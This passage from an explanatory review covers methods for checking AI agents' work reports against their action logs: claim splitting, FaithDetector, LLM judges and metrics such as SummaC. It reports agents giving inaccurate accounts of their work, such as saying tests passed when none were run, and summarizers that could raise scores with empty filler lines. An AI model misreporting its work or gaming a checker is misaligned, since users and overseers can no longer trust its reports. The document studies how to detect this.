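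Finally, ordinary code checks that the cited events exist and that any quoted words appear in them. This check can't confirm that E5 and E7 justify the label, but it saves the user from searching the log for them. The user can read that the agent sent a link after the attachment failed, which is more useful than a score of 0.85 or a warning that S3 is wrong somewhere.

### Splitting too much or too little

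Suppose the model had split S3 into four claims: the agent emailed Dana, the email concerned the report, the report was a PDF, and there was an attachment. E7 supports the first two, E4 supports the third, and a lenient model would accept E5 as support for the fourth. All four claims would pass, although S3 is false. Under FActScore's formula, S3 would score 0 if left whole, 0.5 if split into two claims, and 1 if split into these four.

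*The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes this as a tension between isolating facts and restoring their context. Its remedy is to score the evidence found for each piece again, this time against the full claim. E4 supports "the report was a PDF" but doesn't show how Dana received it, so E4 should score poorly against all of S3.

Splitting too little also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports in its error analysis that the model sometimes treated a statement with several parts as one unit and accepted it on partial evidence. A model could easily make this mistake with S4, because E8 supports the deletion but not the purpose.

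*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes a test for how much context to add when rewriting a claim: missing context is a problem only if adding it would change the verdict. "The tests pass" needs to specify which run, since an earlier run may have failed. "The agent deleted Q3_old.xlsx" doesn't need a time if the log contains only one such deletion.

Language models can split text into claims very accurately when the claims are simple. In *QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026), models played a game in which players with hidden roles move between rooms and then discuss who the impostor is. GPT-5.5 turned each remark into claims of five fixed types, such as where a player had been or whom they had seen. Code then checked the claims against the game's event log. A person found 223 claims in 20 remarks, and the model extracted 220 of them. In a separate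 sample of 200 claims, both the extraction and the verdict were right for 199.

Switching the extractor to Claude Opus 4.7 raised the number of claims from 60.4 to 71.6 per game, so models differ in what they extract as one claim. Work reports are also harder to split than remarks about rooms, because a statement like "production is healthy" doesn't fit a fixed type the way "I was in the kitchen" does.

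### A detector tested on real work reports

The best direct evidence for the method comes from Yang and colleagues. They randomly drew 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents, and took one work report from each where they could. After removing reports that were out of scope or whose scope they couldn't determine, they had 435 reports left. One author labeled the claims in each report by comparing them with the records from before it, and another verified the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it asserted something identifiable that went beyond them.

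Of the 162 reports (37.24%) with an unfaithful claim, 62 had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. The sample covers public projects whose developers chose to share their logs, so the rate may differ elsewhere. The 37.24% figure may also be too low for this sample, because claims the annotators couldn't resolve didn't count as unfaithful.

The team then built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives a report and the preceding records, picks out the checkable claims, and labels each one faithful or unfaithful with evidence and a reason. It uses a taxonomy of reporting errors, drawn from the team's earlier cases, to decide what to look for. For comparison, the team gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

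The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The published percentages imply that 484 claims were unfaithful and 1,872 were faithful, which gives the counts in the last two rows.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision of flags | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
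| Faithful claims flagged | 42 | 78 |

FaithDetector missed about a third as many unfaithful claims and raised roughly half as many false alarms. At that rate, a user would see about one false alarm for every ten reports.

The 57 reports with three or more unfaithful claims must contain over two-thirds of all unfaithful claims, so a few long reports with many errors could sway the result. Yang and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole reports instead of single claims. Their 95% confidence interval for the gain in macro-F1 was 9.7 to 15.5 percentage points.

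### What the comparison isolates

Both methods used the same model and the same records, so the gain must come from how FaithDetector uses them. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show that the taxonomy was responsible. The simple prompt lacked the taxonomy, but it also didn't ask for a verdict on every claim. A model asked whether it can "find any" errors may report a few and stop, which would explain much of the low recall. Testing a prompt that asks for a verdict on every claim but omits the taxonomy would separate the two effects.

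The labels are also a weak point, because the team that wrote them designed the detector too, and they note that the two may share errors. The second author verified existing labels instead of labeling from scratch, so the study didn't measure how often two people would have agreed independently. The test also left out claims that the annotators couldn't resolve. A checker in daily use will be given such claims and should label them "not recorded", but FaithDetector has only two labels, so its accuracy in daily use is probably somewhat below 93%.

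Still, the result is far better than Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's on sessions from the same collection. Their model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rejected only 41% of the claims that the human coder found unsupported. That model was older and smaller, and it judged only claims that simple matching rules had failed to place, which were probably harder.

In one case, a report described a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the saved code loaded them only when the user pressed a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the difference, while the check with the simple prompt found no clear error in the report's account of the implementation.

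The other case is the claim that `npm install` created package-lock.json. The annotators and the simple prompt accepted it, but FaithDetector rejected it.

In the scrolling case, the records show something different from what the report claims, while in the installation case they show the cause and the checker has to infer the effect. A developer could give the checker a list of effects it may assume, such as that a successful export creates a file. The list would have to stay short. In some projects a successful push usually leads to a deployment, but a checker that assumed this would pass reports that a fix is live when the old version is still running.

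### Finding the evidence in a long log

A checker can only label a claim correctly if it finds the right events, and some logs are too long for the model's input. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* reports this problem with traces that repeated the conversation history at every step. Removing the duplicates solved it without losing information, whereas cutting off part of the log might lose some.

In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the log a judge needs. They asked two models whether an agent's final report falsely claimed that a task was complete. The table shows F1 scores averaged over three agents.

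| Judge | Final answer only | With the last 30% of the log | With the full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The first 70% of the log didn't help either judge. Xu and colleagues suspect that failed tool calls, drafts and irrelevant reasoning distracted the judges. Both models are old, and newer ones may handle full logs better. The end of a log is also likely to show whether the task succeeded, but a summary makes claims about earlier events too. The last 30% of the Q3 log is roughly E7 and E8, which leaves out the failed attachment.

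It may help to split the questions among several judges instead of splitting the log. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, a set of judges that each looked for one kind of problem found 267 of the 281 errors that people had marked in agents' traces. A single general judge found at most 154. The errors were in the agents' work, not in summaries of it, and the counts don't include false alarms, which several judges have more chances to raise.

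Code can also reduce the log to the facts that a claim depends on. Smyth and colleagues first computed which files had reached the agent, then gave a language model only that result and the agent's delivered work. The model never saw the log, so it couldn't overlook a file in it. This works well for checking an agent's claim that it read everything, but someone has to know in advance which facts to compute.

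### What checking costs

The reports in Yang and colleagues' test had about six labeled claims each, so a checker that rereads the whole log for every claim would read it about six times per report. Searching for relevant events first or checking all the claims in one pass takes less computation.

Checking claims with code reduces model use further. In QUACK, extracting the claims took about 11,600 tokens per game, 4% of the 297,000 that the models used to play it, and checking them required no model. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reached 45% of their verdicts with simple rules, such as matching a file name in the claim to one in the log. A developer could use rules for those claims, a small model such as MiniCheck for other simple ones, and a large model for the rest.

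Skipping the check also creates work later. When users challenged an unfaithful claim in Yang and colleagues' earlier cases, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent and tool time. The median time was 5.6 minutes, and these figures exclude errors that users didn't notice.

### Linking claims to evidence as the agent works

A checker wouldn't have to search for evidence if the report already identified it. Besides citing a tool result for each sentence, the image question-answering model that Yu and colleagues trained records the relevant part of that result and one of three kinds of support. For the Q3 log, these might be:

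- **Quotation:** "The mail system reported that the attachment was too large" repeats E5.
- **Compression:** "The agent exported the report and sent Dana a link" condenses E4, E6 and E7.
- **Inference:** "The agent sent a link because the attachment was too large" draws a conclusion from E5 to E7.

Readers can use the label "inference" to find sentences that deserve a closer look. A verifier checks that the cited tool call exists, that the evidence is genuine, and that the evidence supports the sentence in the stated way. During training, one invalid record reduces the reward for the whole answer to zero. This training raised the accuracy of the records from 78% to 94%, though some of the gain may come from the model learning what the verifier accepts.

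*NumTrace* (2026), which audits financial reports written by agents, keeps a more detailed record for each number: where it came from, what it measures according to the report and according to the source, and whether the agent copied or calculated it. For a summary's claim that the agent changed Q3 sales to 4800, such a record would show that E2 refers only to cell B14, not to sales.

But a claim can link to evidence that doesn't support it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing, treats "cited" and "supported" as separate relations. In PerplexityAI, a search tool that cites its sources, Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) therefore stores the claim, the evidence and the result of the check separately, so a reviewer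 can list every claim whose evidence is missing or whose check failed.

Separate software can also create the links, so that the agent doesn't have to supply the evidence for its own claims. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside a coding agent and copies its messages and tool calls. A language model groups these records and adds links such as "supports" and "checked by". In one session, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library, and its tests passed. The agent then added protection against missing nodes, wrote another test and ran the tests again. The final report mentioned one passing run, while the links showed which test covered which behavior.

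Kim and colleagues present two case studies but don't measure how many of the model's links are right. They warn that the links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so the program keeps the original records visible.

Claims about outcomes made up 32% of the 20,641 claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted. An action that could have produced an outcome isn't enough to support a claim about it. The two researchers suggest linking each of these claims to the action that verified it and marking those that have no such action. "All tests pass" would then need a link to a test run. In the session where the agent had only searched the test files, there was no test run to link to, so the software could have marked the claim before the developer read it.

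## Agreement between automatic scores and human judges

Researchers usually judge a checker by how often its verdicts match human judgments. SummaC reached 74.4% balanced accuracy on news summaries, and FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 of 93% on coding agents' reports. But verdicts can match for poor reasons, such as shared wording, and the human judgments can also be wrong. Research on both problems has mostly used news, meetings and other prose, so its findings may matter more or less for action logs.

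### Equal scores, different verdicts

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared five checkers, two OpenAI models and three versions of MiniCheck, with human labels on LLM-AggreFact. The two best had almost the same balanced accuracy, 76.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and 76.7% for the largest MiniCheck, but they often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia measured the overlap by dividing the number of claims that both checkers flagged by the number that at least one flagged. They split one of the benchmark's then eleven datasets into its four parts, making 14 in all, and found that the overlap was below 65% on nine and below 50% on five.

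Balanced accuracy can hide such differences because it averages two rates. On one dataset of answers to experts' questions, the two checkers had nearly opposite strengths:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68.5% | 53.1% | 60.8% |
| MiniCheck, largest version | 53.2% | 66.8% | 60.0% |

Estimates of how often a summarizer makes mistakes varied even more. On one set of dialogue summaries, people found an unsupported sentence in 49% of the summaries from one system. GPT-4 Turbo's estimate was 19% and a small version of MiniCheck's was 79%, even though their balanced accuracies on that dataset were nearly the same (68.5% and 68.8%). A company that used one of these checkers to estimate how many of its agent's summaries are wrong could therefore get a figure that is far too low or far too high. All five models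 are now old, and newer ones should make fewer mistakes, but a single accuracy figure would still hide this kind of difference between them.

Godbole and Jia also sorted claims by how many of their word pairs appeared in the source. In summaries and long answers, the checkers detected only about half of the unsupported claims that shared many word pairs with their source. They also often rejected supported claims that shared few.

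Word-overlap metrics are prone to flagging true claims in log summaries and missing false ones. The true claim "corrected a figure" shares almost no words with the event in which the agent changed cell B14, while the false claim that the agent emailed Dana a PDF attachment consists almost entirely of words from the log. Summaries also copy file names and commands exactly, which adds overlap whether or not the claim is true. Writing the event sentences with verbs common in summaries, such as "emailed" instead of "sent a message via SMTP", can slightly reduce the false alarms.

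Checkers also made errors when the evidence for a claim was spread across distant parts of the source. A checker that can't process a whole document at once has to judge the claim against each piece and keep the best result. To measure the effect, Godbole and Jia ran the largest MiniCheck on whole documents and again on pieces of 500 tokens. On claims from Wikipedia, splitting the documents raised the share of supported claims it rejected from 15.7% to 35.7%. On most datasets, splitting was more likely to change its verdict from supported to unsupported when no single piece contained all the word pairs that the claim shared with the document.

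The Q3 log would fit into one piece. At 25 tokens per event, a coding session with 59 events would need about three pieces, and the evidence for "fixed the login bug and reran the tests" could easily be spread across all of them.

The part of the benchmark most like a log is a set of business descriptions that language models wrote from structured Yelp data. GPT-4 Turbo scored 84.7% there and the largest MiniCheck 81.6%, both better than their averages. The two smaller versions of MiniCheck scored only 72.1% and 70.2%, and the weaker of them rejected half of the supported sentences. This kind of checker can therefore work on structured data, but a small model that does well on prose may do much worse on it.

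Choosing a new cut-off can bring a checker's estimated error rate closer to the human one. For the Yelp descriptions, Godbole and Jia used labeled output from one system to find the cut-off at which the two rates matched, then applied it to five other systems. The average mistake in the estimated error rate fell from 15.4 percentage points to 6.0. When they chose the cut-off to maximize balanced accuracy instead, the average mistake rose to 19.3 points. Someone who adapts a checker to logs should therefore decide beforehand whether the aim is to estimate an error rate or to find individual errors.

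### Edits that should not change a score

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six checkers, including QuestEval, MiniCheck, the trained version of SummaC, and GPT-4o-mini prompted to give a score. They first trained a simple classifier to predict human labels from surface features, such as shared word pairs, shared names and relative length. They called a summary easy if the classifier was confident and right about it, and hard if it was confident and wrong.

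All six checkers did best on the easy summaries. QuestEval and SummaC dropped sharply on the others, and even the strongest checkers struggled with the hard ones. Part of the drop is expected because hard summaries are defined as those whose surface features point to the wrong answer, so any checker that gives those features some weight will do worse on them. Still, log summaries probably contain many hard cases. For example, swapping "user" for "agent" makes a sentence false but barely changes its overlap with the log.

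The next test used summaries that people had minimally edited to remove factual errors. A good checker should score the corrected version higher, but SummaC and QuestEval scores did not rise meaningfully. When a language model instead left the errors in place and added an irrelevant sentence from the source, scores rose for every checker except QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini.

Adding a sentence with no facts in it could raise a summary's score. In one example that Ramprasad and Wallace picked out, SummaC scored a summary 0.26, then 0.85 after the sentence "The summary entails the information the document discusses" was added. SummaC scored the added sentence 0.99 by itself, but the average of 0.26 and 0.99 is only 0.63, so averaging doesn't fully explain the increase. Across the test set, adding stock phrases raised the scores of SummaC and the specially trained checkers by about 0.10 to 0.15.

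This weakness matters for agents' reports because they can easily end with a line such as "All steps are recorded above." A summarizer trained to raise its SummaC score might learn to add such lines. Scoring only sentences that make a checkable claim about an event would remove most of the incentive.

GPT-4o-mini was the hardest to fool, but it sometimes relied on facts from its training instead of the source. This was tested with ConflictBank, a dataset that pairs true claims from Wikipedia with false versions and with articles altered to match the false versions. GPT-4o-mini scored a summary with the true fact above one that matched the altered article in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases. This is probably a smaller problem for logs, since a model's training doesn't cover what Dana received. But its training does cover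 how software usually behaves, so it might accept a summary that says a push led to a deployment when the log shows that it didn't.

In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) applied similar edits to summaries of much longer texts. GPT-4o made the edits, which were supposed to preserve the meaning. The source texts were science fiction stories, court judgments and collections of computer science papers, with average lengths of roughly 6,000 to 15,000 tokens. For each summary sentence, the researchers retrieved the most similar source sentences and their neighbors, scored the summary sentence against each passage, and kept the highest score. They then averaged the sentence scores.

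The table shows average scores for the summaries of court judgments:

| Version of the summary | SummaC, zero-shot | SummaC, trained | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Paraphrased | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Simplified | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Shortened | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| With an irrelevant source sentence added | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Reworded with negations | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

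The last row is less worrying than it looks, because some of the edits plainly reversed the meaning and a good checker should have lowered its score for those. The edit was supposed to preserve meaning, for example by replacing "expensive" with "not cheap". In a published example, however, it turned a statement that certain models learn from observations of fluid dynamics into a denial. An entailment model found contradictions in 54% to 68% of the edited sentences, depending on the dataset, though Mujahid and colleagues attribute this partly to checking sentences one at a time.

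The results in the other rows are harder to justify. A language model can describe the same log in different words each time, and with the trained version of SummaC, paraphrasing alone could move a summary across a cut-off. The right cut-off also depends on the kind of text. Human-written summaries of the stories averaged only 0.13 with the zero-shot version, so a cut-off that works for news could reject nearly all of them. MiniCheck's scores were much steadier, but Mujahid and colleagues didn't compare any scores with human judgments, so the steadier scores could still be wrong.

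They also measured how similar each summary sentence was, on average, to all the sentences in the source. For the stories and the court judgments, scores tended to fall as this similarity rose. They attribute this to high-similarity sentences condensing information from many places, so that no single passage supports them well. For the computer science papers, many of the scores rose instead, perhaps because several papers stated the same thing.

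Automatic scores might be too low for some sentences in a log summary and too high for others. "The agent cleaned up the project" might get a low score even if it is true, because it condenses forty different events. If the last test run failed, "The tests passed" might still get a high score because it matches a dozen nearly identical runs. Retrieving log entries by similarity could make this second error worse, because the earlier runs might crowd out the last one.

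A checker's scores should also fall in proportion to the number of errors. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, had language models rewrite correct answers in five versions, from a faithful paraphrase to one full of mistakes, and tested whether checkers scored them in that order. Methods that split an answer into claims, which also use language models, tracked the decline better than language models that judged the answer directly. This is consistent with GPT-4o-mini's good results with harmless edits, because ignoring a change of wording and noticing one more error are different skills.

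For logs, a developer could similarly extend the test that swaps "user" and "agent" by adding errors one at a time to a correct summary and checking that the score falls with each.

### Errors in the human labels

Godbole and Jia assumed that their human labels were accurate. If they weren't, a good checker could score poorly. Suppose people label 10 of 100 summaries inconsistent but miss errors in 9 of the other 90. A perfect checker would flag 19 summaries, but its precision measured against the labels would be only 10/19, or 0.53. A worse checker that missed the same 9 errors would appear to beat it.

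Zhang and colleagues argue that this happens because people who give one label to a whole summary tend to approve it when most of it is right. Their main evidence is that human labels often correlate better with the average sentence verdict than with the minimum. The size of this difference is a poor measure of how many labels are wrong, because the two correlations would be similar even with perfect labels.

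To see why, suppose that annotators and the model make no mistakes, and that annotators reject a summary if any sentence is unfaithful. The labels then have a correlation of exactly 1 with the minimum. If each summary has M sentences and each sentence independently has a probability p of being faithful, the correlation with the average is:

√[M × p^(M−1) / (1 + p + … + p^(M−1))]

For four sentences and a probability of 0.9, this comes to √(2.916/3.439), or 0.92. In a simulation based on one of the four benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues found no difference between the two correlations even though 40% of the simulated labels followed the lenient rule.

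A more informative measure is the share of summaries labeled faithful in which all five models flagged a sentence. This share was 2% and 7% on two benchmarks and 14% and 40% on the other two. The two higher figures need some caution. In a sample from the 40% benchmark, more than half of the sentences were fragments or too unclear to judge. In the 14% benchmark, the "faithful" summaries are the articles' original reference summaries, so an unsupported sentence may come from how the dataset was built rather than from a careless annotator.

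Human judges still miss some errors when they label sentences individually. Zhang and colleagues took about 10,000 summary sentences that people had labeled one at a time and split each into around five claims. All five models flagged an unsupported claim in 13.9% of the sentences labeled faithful in one dataset and 9.8% in the other. The researchers reread 20 of these sentences and confirmed an error in nine. If that proportion held for the rest, people had overlooked an error in roughly 5% of the sentences they approved, not counting errors that at least one model missed.

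Some of the confirmed errors have close equivalents in log summaries. One sentence cited resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386, which is like naming the wrong commit. Another reported a proposal to provide land for housing as if the city had already agreed to it, much as an agent might report a planned test as done.

For action-log summaries, it seems best to label each claim separately and require the annotator to cite the events that justify the label. Yang and colleagues did this for coding agents' reports. Having two people label the claims independently would also help, since someone reviewing an existing label may be inclined to accept it.

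### A human rater and an LLM judge on agent traces

Vineis and colleagues compared human ratings with those of an LLM judge on narratives of agents' work. They had a language model write up to three narratives for each of 32 traces: one from the structured report their method builds in checked steps, one from a report the model filled in all at once, and one directly from the raw trace. Some attempts failed, which left 86 narratives with both human and LLM ratings on most criteria.

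To rate faithfulness, the human compared the narrative with the trace, while the judge compared it with the structured report from the full method. Agreement between them therefore depends on the quality of that report as well as on the judge. The definition of faithfulness also covered omissions, so the ratings reflect both whether the narrative's claims are supported and how much it leaves out.

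| Criterion | Raw agreement | Weighted kappa | Negative recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 74% | 0.63 | 14 of 16 |
| Completeness | 79% | 0.28 | 9 of 25 |
| Language | 84% | 0.52 | 7 of 16 |
| Overall quality | 67% | 0.41 | 11 of 33 |

Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. In the version used here, a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. For raw agreement and negative recall, the researchers reduced each rating to "accept" or "reject".

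The judge caught 14 of the 16 narratives that the human rejected as unfaithful, but the published percentages imply that it also rejected 20 that the human had accepted, for a precision of 0.41. One likely reason is that a judge that has only the structured report can't tell a true detail the report left out from an invented one.

The judge was too lenient about completeness. It rejected only 11 narratives, and the human agreed about nine of them. It accepted all 23 narratives written from the raw trace, although the human found seven of those incomplete. Vineis and colleagues suggest that the judge may have given more weight to fluency or the appearance of completeness.

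This leniency could change the outcome of a study. On the four-point completeness scale, the human rated narratives from the full method 0.85 points higher on average than those written from the raw trace. On a larger set of 417 pairs, the difference in the LLM judge's ratings was only 0.07 points. An LLM judge's overall completeness score is therefore a poor substitute for checking the summary against a list of events it should mention.

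Raw agreement can be very high and mean almost nothing. The human and the judge also rated whether 63 of the narratives matched the reports they were written from. The published figures imply these counts:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Human accepts (60) | 59 | 1 |
| Human rejects (3) | 3 | 0 |

The automatic judge and the human ratings agreed on whether to accept or reject 59 of 63 narratives (94%), but the judge accepted all three that the human ratings rejected. Accepting every narrative would have given agreement on 60 (95%). Because both rejected few narratives, the agreement expected by chance was also about 94%. Kappa for the accept-or-reject verdicts was −0.02, and weighted kappa for the full scale was −0.09.

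A low kappa doesn't prove that a judge is bad. For the 32 narratives from the full method, the human and the judge agreed on faithfulness 97% of the time, yet weighted kappa was only 0.09. The human hadn't rejected any of those narratives, so the comparison couldn't show whether the judge would detect a bad one. A test of a checker on log summaries therefore needs plenty of bad summaries, even if the summarizer seldom produces them.

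The judge's negative recall was measured on only 16 unfaithful narratives. If we treat them as independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 97%. The true uncertainty is greater because the traces came from only 12 questions. Vineis and colleagues didn't report how well two people agreed, so it is unclear whether a second person would have matched the human ratings better than the judge did.

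Narratives rated only partly faithful also seem to have counted as accepted, since the number of rejections matches the number of outright "Disagree" ratings. By that standard, a summary with one false claim among several true ones could pass.

The kappa of 0.63 comes only from question-answering tasks, so it doesn't estimate agreement on summaries of desktop work, where the judge would have to notice errors about a recipient or a public link.

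### The missing test on action logs

No published study appears to have run SummaC or QAGS on action logs and compared the results with human labels. The closest direct evidence comes from coding sessions, where the tools tested were FaithDetector and the judge that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used. Both tools rely on large language models, so their results can't show how SummaC or QAGS would perform on the same logs.

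Researchers could test the metrics directly on the claims that Yang and colleagues labeled, which include 484 unfaithful ones, enough to measure negative recall properly. They could rewrite the logs as event sentences, give the same claims to SummaC, a question-answering check, MiniCheck and a large language model, and choose each checker's cut-off on sessions left out of the test. They should report recall and precision separately for wrong attributions, overstated success and unsupported causes, because a checker might do well on one and miss most of another.

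That test would not cover omissions, because the annotators labeled only the claims in the reports. It would not cover office work either. To test that, someone would have to collect logs of agents handling email, spreadsheets and files, and ask users, before showing them a summary, which events they would want to know about.
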